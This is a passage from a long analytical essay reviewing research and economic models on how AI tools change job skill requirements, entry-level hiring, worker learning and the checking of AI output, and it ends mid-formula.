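The nurse practitioner in this example still makes the diagnosis, with help. The expertise model leaves out such help because it gives each task to either a person or a machine. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, therefore add a third possibility, simplification, in which AI reduces the skill a task requires. In their model, AI can also make everyone faster at a task or replace people in it, and a worker's output depends on how well the worker's skills match the task's requirements. Simplification helps less skilled workers most. A drafting tool, for example, does more for a clerk who writes badly than for one who writes well.

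Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. They asked several language models to rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task. If AI progresses moderately, the model predicts that the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages will fall by 24% and that average wages will rise by 28%. In the model, simplification causes most of the fall in inequality. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs.

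These figures are based on the assumption that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt added adoption costs, which are highest for less skilled workers, the wage ratio still fell by 15%, but average wages rose by only 0.3%. The forecast of lower inequality therefore depends less on universal adoption than the forecast of higher pay does.

The model also predicts that workers will become less skilled. It assumes that people learn by doing tasks somewhat beyond their ability, so easier tasks teach them less.

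Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, estimated how many more people could enter each occupation with the help of AI. They had language models rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, then rate it again assuming the worker had a capable AI assistant. After removing the tasks that AI could do alone, they counted how many more workers would meet the new requirement.

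Occupations with almost the same exposure to AI differed widely in how many people could newly enter them. That number tended to rise with the expertise an occupation required but dropped sharply at the top. Even if surgeons needed to know much less, few more people could become surgeons, since hardly anyone else is close to qualifying.

Like Althoff and Reichardt, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that easier entry narrows the pay gaps between occupations. But Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that AI saves more time in expert occupations, which widens the gaps by more than easier entry narrows them, so inequality rises overall. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, time savings and automation barely affect relative pay. The two studies also measure inequality differently. One uses the ratio of high to low wages, which includes differences among people in the same occupation. Which forecast is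 right depends largely on whether the most expert workers also gain the most productivity.

Neither study shows that AI has lowered what jobs require. Both assume lower requirements, based on language models' ratings, and calculate what would follow. Althoff and Reichardt report that their ratings agree with experts' assessments and with changes in the skills employers advertise for. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that ratings of how much easier AI makes a task are hard to check.

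### When the rest of the job matters more

AI can also change which of a worker's abilities count. A law firm might once have hired junior lawyers who were good at reviewing documents. If AI reviews the documents, the same lawyers may spend their time with clients, which some will do better than others.

Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, built a model of this process. Each occupation divides a worker's time among several tasks, and the logarithm of the wage depends on the worker's skill at each task, weighted by its share of the time. When a machine takes over a task, the other tasks expand in proportion to fill the time. The resulting change in the log wage is:

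a × (r − s)

Here a is the share of time the automated task used to take, s is the worker's skill at that task, and r is the worker's average skill at the remaining tasks, weighted by the time each now takes. Suppose two people do the same job for the same pay, and AI takes over the analysis.

| Task | Time before | Time after | First worker's skill | Second worker's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
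| Analysis | 40% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Dealing with clients | 40% | 67% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Keeping records | 20% | 33% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted skill before | | | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted skill after | | | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The first worker's pay falls by about 18% and the second's rises by about 14%, apart from any change that affects everyone in the occupation. Both workers would have the same exposure score.

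Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 kinds and inferred people's skills from their wages and job choices over many years. They assumed that AI automates mainly information processing. Under that assumption, moderate exposure raises pay on average and high exposure lowers it. People who stay in highly exposed occupations have both the largest gains and the largest losses. Many of those who lose pay can't avoid the loss by changing jobs, because AI also reduces what they could earn in the occupations that suit them.

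Pay for social skills rises, as does pay for manual work that is hard to automate, while pay for analytical skills falls. Since analytical skills are more common among high earners, low earners gain slightly more overall. This would reverse part of the pattern in the 2003 task model, in which cheaper computers made analytical work more valuable.

Freund and Mann call their work an "if-then" analysis, so it is a projection too. It reproduces the rise in the value of social skills around 2000, which gives some reason to trust its treatment of earlier technology. But it assumes that people's skills never change, and its estimates of how workers divide their time come from diaries that a language model wrote. Its forecast is also somewhat at odds with Althoff and Reichardt's finding that mathematical skills hold their value, although both models predict that manual skills will do fairly well.

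### Higher levels, narrower range

The projections allow requirements to rise or fall. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities*, measured requirements directly, using O\*NET's ratings of the abilities, skills and knowledge that American occupations needed between 2011 and 2025. They found that greater exposure to AI went with higher required proficiency in some capabilities, but that the more exposed occupations came to need a narrower range of them.

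Spenner's definition of complexity includes both the level and the scope of a job's tasks, so by that definition these jobs rose in level but narrowed in scope. The craftsman in Babbage's scheme likewise did harder work each hour, with less variety. A worker with a narrower job may also find it harder to move to a different one.

The period studied begins more than a decade before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so generative AI can't explain all of the change. O\*NET also updates its ratings unevenly, which could create false trends or hide real ones in occupations its staff haven't recently reviewed. The result is still more relevant to the question than any exposure score, because the ratings describe what workers need to be able to do.

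Job advertisements are another measure of what jobs require, with less delay. Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity*, found that demand for workers and skill requirements both fell in jobs made up of structured mental tasks and rose in jobs where people work alongside AI. The data cover nearly all American vacancies from 2019 to March 2025. After the launch of ChatGPT, postings fell by 13% in the occupations most open to automation and grew by 20% in those where AI was more likely to assist people, such as financial analysis and microbiology. These figures come from *Enhance or Eliminate* (SUFE, 2026), the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' reprint of a Harvard Business School article about the study.

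Advertisements in the first group also listed 7% fewer of the skills AI could replace, and fewer new skills. In the second group, employers asked more often for AI-related skills, such as writing prompts. These changes look like deskilling in some jobs and upskilling in others, but the number of skills listed is a poor measure of how difficult they are. If an advertisement drops "data entry" and "filing" but keeps "tax law", it lists fewer skills for what may be a harder job. The wording could also change while the work stays the same, if employers have started to write their advertisements with AI.

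*Skill Deprioritization* (Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) studied the skills that firms use to organise work. It compared hiring by 1,820 listed American companies before and after ChatGPT's release, and tested whether the more exposed companies changed more than the others. Demand for coordination skills fell by 21.3%, and postings that involved dividing work into tasks fell by 23%. Demand for skills in monitoring staff also fell, but demand for skills in resolving conflicts, assigning people to tasks and designing incentives did not change significantly.

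These results complicate Freund and Mann's forecast about social skills. Coordinating and communicating with colleagues are social skills by most definitions, yet the companies wanted less of them. Employers may value skill at settling disputes more than skill at passing information around. Devigili and colleagues interpret the changes as early signs of what companies expected AI to do, since many had barely begun to use it. Demand for these skills could also have fallen because companies hired fewer project managers, in which case no project manager's job has become less skilled.

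### Have jobs changed, or only the mix of jobs?

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, tried to separate these two possibilities. They drew about 9.4 million advertisements from a database of more than 188 million that American employers posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and classify them by whether current AI tools could greatly reduce the time they took. This measure changes when an employer changes the tasks it lists for a job, unlike a fixed score for each occupation.

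The average exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, employers' shift towards less exposed kinds of job (a composition effect) accounted for 52% of the decline in exposure. Changes in the tasks within the same kind of job (a content effect) accounted for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two accounted for the rest.

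But Wang and colleagues measured exposure, which can fall whether a job comes to require more skill or less. If employers stopped asking analysts to write reports, for example, exposure would fall. The job may have become harder if the analysts now advise clients, but it has become easier if they mostly schedule meetings. Exposure also peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so something else must have started the decline.

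### What would remain without AI's tasks

In its Economic Index report of January 2026, the AI company Anthropic examined which tasks people used its Claude models for and what each occupation would look like without those tasks. The tasks people brought to Claude required more education, on average, than tasks in the wider economy, so removing them would make the remaining work less skilled overall. Travel agents, for example, would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases. In some other occupations, workers would lose their least skilled tasks instead. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the report that this use of Claude might foreshadow "a net-deskilling effect on many jobs".

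Anthropic's calculation only removes tasks, whereas O\*NET's ratings also include any new work an occupation has gained. This difference may explain why Anthropic's result appears to contradict Cantarella and colleagues' finding that requirements rose in some respects. New work can matter a lot, as the new content in German training curricula showed.

The calculation also treats using AI for a task as giving the task up. A travel agent who plans a trip with Claude may still have to know whether a connection is realistic or a hotel is suitable. Anthropic's result therefore describes a possible future for these jobs, based on how people use one company's product, and doesn't measure what employers now require.

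Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings gives the expertise model some support. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, the study found that advertised wages rose only where automation raised the expertise required for the remaining work. But it used a language model to estimate these changes in expertise, so it links wages to predicted requirements rather than observed ones.

### Fewer jobs for beginners?

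The most widely discussed finding about AI and employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who in 2025 analysed records from ADP, an American payroll company. Brookings reports that they found employment of young workers had fallen further in occupations more exposed to AI, while exposure made little difference for older workers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise the American research as showing that companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%, but they report economic effects of less than 1% in Denmark.

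Other American data are less worrying. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in the government's Current Population Survey that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations. The survey is much smaller than the payroll records, which makes it hard to examine young workers separately, so both findings may be correct.

Timing raises a more serious doubt. Iscenko and Millet found in 2026 that postings did fall more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, before the public could use ChatGPT. They thought rising interest rates were a better explanation. Frank and colleagues reported similar results. Brookings adds that exposed occupations may also differ from others in pandemic hiring and in how easily staff can work from home. It concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

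An early start rules out ChatGPT as the original cause of the decline, but AI could still have made a difference later. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that in their earlier study, hiring of young people fell especially sharply at firms that had adopted AI. Interest rates rose for adopters and non-adopters alike, so a purely financial explanation is less likely. But the firms that adopted AI early may also have been the ones that hired too many people in the pandemic. The evidence seems to justify suspecting that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some American firms, but it doesn't show by how much.

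Autor and Thompson expected AI to make junior programming jobs easier to enter, with lower pay and possibly more employment. If AI caused the fall in employment, that suggests firms are instead giving beginners' tasks to AI, or to senior staff who use it. The expertise model doesn't cover a beginner's job that AI has mostly taken over.

None of these employment studies measures what the remaining jobs require. A firm that stops hiring junior analysts will have a more experienced staff even if no analyst's work has changed. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence about the jobs themselves. Among senior postings, about 71% of the change in exposure since late 2023 came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs. Among junior postings, both the mix and the tasks changed, so beginners may face fewer openings in some fields and different work in those that remain.

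## When AI improves a worker's output, does the worker become more skilled?

A person who uses translation software to write a good letter in French may know no more French afterwards. Most studies of AI at work measure how well people perform with the tool. Fewer take the tool away and test people's own ability. Only these tests can show whether people have become more or less skilled, and good performance with AI is a poor predictor of how people do on them.

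### Who performs better with AI?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies based on each customer chat, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not have it yet.

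Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as those with more than six months did without it. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

The assistant seems to have passed on the methods of the best agents. After the company introduced it, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, who had less to gain because the advice resembled what they already did. This is similar to the transfer of knowledge from workers to employers that Braverman described, although here it also helped other workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the best agents followed the suggestions more and more, so they may contribute fewer new solutions for training later versions of the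 assistant.

The first experiments with ChatGPT in 2023 had similar results. Noy and Zhang found that people finished professional writing tasks faster with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped management consultants with some tasks but made them worse at tasks beyond its abilities. In both experiments, weaker performers made most of the gains.

Later research mostly agrees, with some important exceptions. In field experiments with 4,867 software developers at three companies, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. According to *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), junior developers gained 21 to 40% and senior ones 7 to 16%. But *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes a trial in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower on projects they knew well. They were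 using tools from early 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of current systems. In an experiment with small businesses in Kenya, AI advice improved results for the more successful owners and worsened them for the less successful.

The difference may depend on whether following the tool's suggestion is enough. A support agent can usually send the suggested reply, but a business owner who receives ten pieces of advice has to know which one suits the business. In the second case, AI adds to what people already know instead of replacing it.

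### When the assistant stopped working

Novices who catch up with experts by using AI may have learned something, or they may only be passing on the machine's answers. The customer-service study allows a rare test of this because the assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours. If agents had only been copying it, their chats should have become longer again during these outages.

During major outages of the assistant, agents' chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before they first used it. Agents who had used the assistant for a month were hardly any faster without it than they had been originally, but those who had used it for three months were faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning improved most, while those who had often ignored them did not improve. This makes it less likely that the gains came only from more practice at the job.

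Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these estimates noisy, because outages were rare and customers may have had different problems during them. When the assistant was working, chats were only 10 to 15% shorter than before. Agents are unlikely to work faster without help than with it, so the outage chats were probably unusual. The researchers also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether agents solved the customer's problem. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that people can learn from AI in an ordinary job.

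### Better work without more knowledge

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested ability more directly in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. They ran a randomised trial with 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. One group had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, and the other had 20 minutes on the websites where data scientists look things up. The consultants then attempted 90-minute data-science tasks that the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone.

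The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction than those without it. On the coding and statistics tasks, those who already had some coding skill did as well as professional data scientists working without AI. But when both groups later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than those who hadn't. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton because it improved the consultants' performance only while they were using it.

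This trial found no sign that the consultants lost skill. They seem to have learned about as much as the control group while producing much better work. But they became overconfident about ChatGPT and were worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve.

A more recent experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found that less educated participants who had used AI still did modestly better on follow-up questions after losing access to it than those who had not used it. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so they may have remembered the answer without becoming better at solving such problems.

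### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers who had to learn something to finish the job, whereas learning was not the main purpose of the work in the two earlier experiments. The 52 participants used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half of them could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

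The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. People without AI made more errors while they worked and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned to find and explain them.

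Anthropic, where Tamkin works, described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The result therefore seems to apply to anyone learning something new, not just beginners.

The quiz came immediately after the work, so it could not measure what participants would remember a month later. They were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to understand Trio than a programmer who expects to use it for years. But Shen and Tamkin expect learning to suffer more with newer tools that write code without much prompting, because people in the experiment still had to think about what to ask.

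Trials with other kinds of learners have had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. Once they lost access to AI, those who had used it did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and miss the experience of working through difficulties.

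### Which ways of using AI preserved learning?

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
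| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable, so the table can't show that the other twelve would have learned more by copying them.

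A trial in high-school mathematics avoids this problem because the researchers decided what kind of help each student received. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice sessions than students without it, but 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), most of this harm disappeared when students used a version that guided them through the work.

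The customer-service study seems to contradict these findings, since the agents who relied on AI most also learned most. One explanation is that agents who sent a suggested reply found out within seconds whether it had calmed the customer, and did this many times a day for months, while programmers who pasted in working code had no reason to look at it again. A suggested reply is also an example, in plain English, of the skill the agent needs, whereas finished code doesn't show how to find an error. The studies also measured different things, which may explain part of the apparent contradiction. An agent can get faster by learning a few good phrases, which the programmers' quiz would not have counted as understanding.

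### Did endoscopists lose a skill they already had?

The programmers failed to acquire a skill. The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The 19 endoscopists in the study had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

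In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods and had no group of endoscopists who never used AI, so something other than AI use may have changed between them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the mix of patients and the time of year as possibilities. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, and the doctors did not know why many had come. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change significantly, although these were too rare for the study to detect a modest decline.

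Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for 28 years, especially as they still worked without AI on many days. They may instead have paid less attention. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that endoscopists who expect the software to mark growths may spend less effort watching for them and more on other parts of the examination. Another letter cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when AI was helping. A habit of waiting for the marker would also lower detection, but it might be easier to correct than a lost skill.

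Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through three phases and counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
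| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists improved while they had AI. Most of the apparent gain that remained afterwards came from a change in who did the examinations, as the three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates each did 25 or fewer in the last phase. After allowing for differences between endoscopists, the researchers found no clear sign of learning or loss, although the small numbers make the result for novices less certain.

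A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 examinations. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reports that endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. The study was done at one centre, and some of its researchers had helped develop the AI software.

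None of the three studies randomly assigned some endoscopists to work without AI throughout. But the Norwegian and Japanese studies followed people for longer, and their results make a rapid, general loss of skill unlikely. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

A loss of skill seems more plausible when a machine takes over a whole task for years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When their firm removed the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The endoscopists, by contrast, still had to steer the camera and look at the screen when the software was on.

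### What recruiters notice about themselves

Few experiments have tested ability in ordinary office jobs, but interviews suggest how a skill might fade. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI to write job descriptions, screen applicants and summarise interviews. Several had become reluctant to read applications in full. One used ChatGPT to write interview questions about technology she didn't understand, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". She thought she would have learned much more from a proper training session.

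The problem seemed worst among junior recruiters. One with a year's experience feared being unable to work without ChatGPT, so she was trying to become more independent. When the interviewers asked which tasks she shouldn't use it for, she couldn't think of any. More experienced recruiters often had firm views about which tasks these were, perhaps because they had once done every step themselves.

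Some recruiters also learned from AI. One had ChatGPT write Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and learned to write one kind without help. Similarly, the programmers who asked for explanations did well in the quiz.

These are people's impressions of their own skill, which nobody tested. The researchers contacted 560 people to find most of their participants, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger feelings about AI than those who didn't. The interviews are more useful for showing how recruiters came to stop practising than for estimating how many have lost a skill.

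### Why firms might automate too much junior work

Failure to acquire a skill is harder to notice than the loss of one, because a beginner has no earlier results to compare against, as an experienced endoscopist does. The airline pilots in the NASA simulator could still handle an aircraft after years of automation, probably because they had learned to do it well at the start. Someone who never learned would not have that skill to use when the automation fails. A firm might not notice that its junior staff lack a skill until its senior staff retire.

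*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that existing data are badly suited to detecting how AI affects workers' skills. Records of AI use cover millions of people but show only how they apply the skills they have. Experiments can show whether people are learning, but only on a small scale. The paper therefore warns that widespread harm could go undetected, but it does not claim that such harm has occurred.

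*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) explains why firms might cause deskilling even if each acts sensibly. In Ide's model, production needs an expert's knowledge and some routine work, which either a novice or a machine can do. Novices who do the routine work see how experts deal with problems and so pick up tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. In return, they accept lower wages. When they become experts, they pass the knowledge on to the next novices.

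Suppose a machine can do a novice's work for $25,000 a year. The novice could earn $30,000 in another job and needs all of it to live on, but a year working beside an expert would add $20,000 to their later earnings. If the novice had savings, they would take the job for as little as $10,000, and the expert would hire them. Without savings they can't accept less than $30,000, so the expert buys the machine. Both also ignore the benefit to the people the novice would later have taught. For these two reasons, more work is automated than would be best for society as a whole.

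Ide estimates the effect on economic growth with the formula:

D = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/h))^(h/T)]

D is the fall in annual growth of output per person, in percentage points. g is the growth rate before automation (Ide uses 2%), and a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over. x is the share of growth that comes from passing on existing knowledge instead of having new ideas (65%). h measures how widely experts differ in knowledge (0.5), and T is the number of years people spend in each stage, first as novices and then as experts (20).

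Ide estimates that annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points if machines take over 5% of entry-level tasks, and by about 0.35 points if they take over 30%. Ide then combined these figures with other economists' forecasts of AI's immediate productivity gains. In the 30% case, AI raises output by 7% at first, but the gain is gone within 20 years, and output in 2100 is about 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

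Ide presents this as a rough illustration. It leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up innovation, which could easily outweigh a loss of a third of a percentage point. It also assumes that all entry-level tasks teach something, but automating one that doesn't, such as retyping addresses, saves money without reducing learning. Ide thinks firms would still automate somewhat too much unless every automated task taught nothing. If firms create new junior jobs after 20 years, growth recovers, although some knowledge is lost for good.

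Tools that help novices without replacing them have the opposite effect, because they make novices more worth hiring. In the model, an AI adviser for experts helps people who learned too little when they were young, but it also gives novices less reason to learn. AI may have affected entry-level hiring at some American firms, which would fit Ide's account.

### Can training replace the lost practice?

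Beginners can learn in ways other than doing the work a firm needs. Pilots practise on simulators, and doctors spend years treating patients under supervision in residencies. German apprentices follow a curriculum that can change when technology does. If AI takes over the routine work, employers could set aside time for practice without AI. The letters about the Polish study recommend this for endoscopists, along with separate tests of how well they perform with and without AI.

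As this reply says, the practice can be replaced, but someone has to pay for the replacement. Junior lawyers earn fees while they learn by reviewing documents, but not while they do exercises. In Ide's model, the market provides too little training for this reason, so Ide suggests subsidizing training and mentoring or taxing entry-level automation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether firms will provide the training on their own.

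Automation can also reduce the hands-on practice in formal training. Residents learn largely by doing real procedures, and Ide cites research by Matthew Beane finding that junior surgeons' practical skills deteriorated after hospitals adopted surgical robots. Simulators can replace some of this practice, but as Bainbridge noted, they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. There is also little evidence yet about which remedies prevent deskilling from AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that no established solution exists.

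Exams without AI might give people a reason to practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nothing stops people from using AI. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill, except among users linked to the teams for two major contests. Contestants had to qualify by their own skill, so people who let AI do their practice would mostly have been eliminated. So some people can use AI heavily and still become very good, but these users were unusually talented and motivated, and the qualifying process may have selected such people without changing how anyone practised.

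### Does the loss matter if the tool is always there?

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that endoscopists are reallocating skill rather than losing it. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people can spend their attention on the rest. Few people, for instance, mind that they can't calculate a square root by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues think relying on a tool becomes unsafe only if nobody keeps the abilities needed when it is missing, working badly or misleading.

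Losing access to a tool is probably the smallest of these problems in most offices. The customer-service outages lasted hours at most, and a recruiter who loses ChatGPT for an afternoon can wait for it to come back. People in an aircraft or an operating theatre may not have time to wait.

A misleading tool is a bigger concern because the person needs the skill even while the tool appears to be working. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging because they expected programmers to keep checking AI-written code. If AI becomes more reliable than programmers at finding its own errors, knowing Trio may matter no more than knowing how to extract square roots by hand. Otherwise, the programmers who learned least are also the least able to catch its mistakes.

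The loss could matter to workers even if the tool never failed. In Autor and Thompson's model, expertise earns a premium only while it is scarce. With ChatGPT, some consultants did a data scientist's tasks as well as a data scientist, but many other people with ChatGPT could do the same and would compete with them. A consultant who learned data science would have a skill to offer another employer that those people lack.

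## What do the older theories predict for people who check AI output?

Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft its decisions on claims, and its claims handlers check the drafts instead of writing the decisions. The older theories are mostly about people who make things, but each has implications for these handlers' skill and pay. Those implications depend on what checking involves, and it involves at least four tasks.

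| Task | Does it take the skill of producing the work? | Could a programmer write it as rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | Little if the error is obvious, most of it if the output is plausible | For some errors |
| Finding the cause | Usually | For known faults |
| Repairing the output | Yes, unless the AI can redo it | For simple corrections |
| Taking responsibility | Not to sign, but to know whether to sign | Rules can assign responsibility, but a person or firm has to bear it |

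If a draft pays $9,000 under a policy with a $5,000 limit, a line of code can catch the mistake. If the draft is based on a misreading of a surveyor's report, the handler must understand the report about as well as someone writing the decision to catch it. Omissions can be even harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) describes an experiment in which 221 business students used software to search for earlier patents. The relevant patent used different wording from the new application, so the software was unlikely to find it. Students who had an expert's advice on adding search terms were more likely to succeed.

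Noticing whether work is right sometimes takes much less skill than producing it. In another experiment that Crowston and Bolici review, 50 people who weren't programmers used AI to reproduce a web page. They could see whether the page looked right, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as professionals.

A handler who notices a wrong payment still has to find out whether the error came from the customer's form, the policy wording or the AI's reading of them, because the cause shows which other claims may have the same fault. Repair is the closest of the four tasks to the old job, but it may take less time than noticing. Programmers who used an early version of the coding assistant Copilot spent over 20% of their time thinking about or verifying its suggestions and about 10% editing them.

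In the studies they reviewed, Crowston and Bolici found several cases in which skill at evaluating the output gave experienced workers an advantage, but no case in which skill at writing prompts did. Software that suggested billing codes for medical records sped up all the coders who used it, but it helped experienced coders most because they could rule out wrong suggestions more quickly.

### What each theory implies for the claims office

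Babbage's principle implies that the insurer should divide the checking by skill. Suppose a check takes six minutes, a skilled handler costs $50 an hour and an unskilled one costs $20. Having skilled handlers check everything costs $5 a claim. Having unskilled handlers check everything and pass a tenth of the claims to skilled colleagues for a second check costs $2.50. Most checkers would then be low-paid, and a few senior people would settle the doubtful cases.

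This saving depends on the unskilled handlers knowing which claims to pass on. A pin-maker can see which step is difficult, but a wrong decision on a claim looks right if it is well written. If the unskilled handlers notice only 60% of the errors, the senior handlers may never see the other 40%. Braverman would also expect managers to turn the senior handlers' corrections into rules, so that the work needs fewer senior handlers.

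In Bright's scheme, the machine eventually takes over inspection and correction as well. People would therefore check AI output only while AI can write a decision but can't reliably test it. As AI becomes able to test its own drafts, the handler would become a watchman and need less skill. This would happen however managers divide the work, and senior handlers would have little left to settle.

People usually take the theory of skill-biased technical change to mean that educated checkers will gain. In Katz and Murphy's model, they gain if AI makes graduates more productive, for example, by letting one graduate approve as many claims as three used to decide. But if AI does the graduates' work itself, it acts more like an increase in the supply of graduates, which lowers the skill premium. The usual prediction therefore assumes that AI can't do much of the checking.

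The routine-task model predicts that software will take over the checks that follow explicit rules, such as comparing a payment with the policy limit. People will keep the checks that need judgement, such as deciding whether a claimant's story is believable, and this judgement will become more valuable. But generative AI doesn't need written rules, so while the model can suggest which checks will be automated first, it gives little reason to think that people will keep any of them.

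According to the expertise model, the outcome depends on which part of the handlers' old job AI took over. If it took over the standard letters and left people the disputed claims, the job requires more expertise and pay rises. If it took over assessing claims and left people to confirm that each form has a signature, more people can do the job and pay falls.

Some validation roles fit neither case. A claims handler who judges an AI's assessments still needs to know how to assess a claim, whereas Autor and Thompson assume that once a machine takes over a task, nobody in the economy needs the expertise for it. The handler's job is as hard to enter as before, but each decision takes less time, so pay depends largely on whether the insurer has enough extra claims to fill the time saved.

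Bainbridge's argument implies that handlers will lose skill over the years as they get less practice at catching errors. A handler who checks 80 claims a day will meet about four errors a day if 5% of the drafts are wrong, but only two a week if 0.5% are. Developers will probably fix the common and obvious faults first, so the remaining errors will be harder to notice. Bainbridge would therefore expect the job to need more skill, whereas Bright would expect it to need less.

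An experiment with recruiters, which Crowston and Bolici also describe, suggests that people may stop paying attention before they lose skill. Expert recruiters with a less accurate AI system were more likely to examine job applications carefully, and those who did judged them better than recruiters who simply followed a more accurate system. Among recruiters with the more accurate system, the experienced ones did worse than the less experienced.

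### How much is skill in checking worth?

An employer who cares only about money will pay extra for a skilled checker if the additional errors that person catches would have cost more than the extra wages. The value of skill for each item is:

V = e × L × (d − u)

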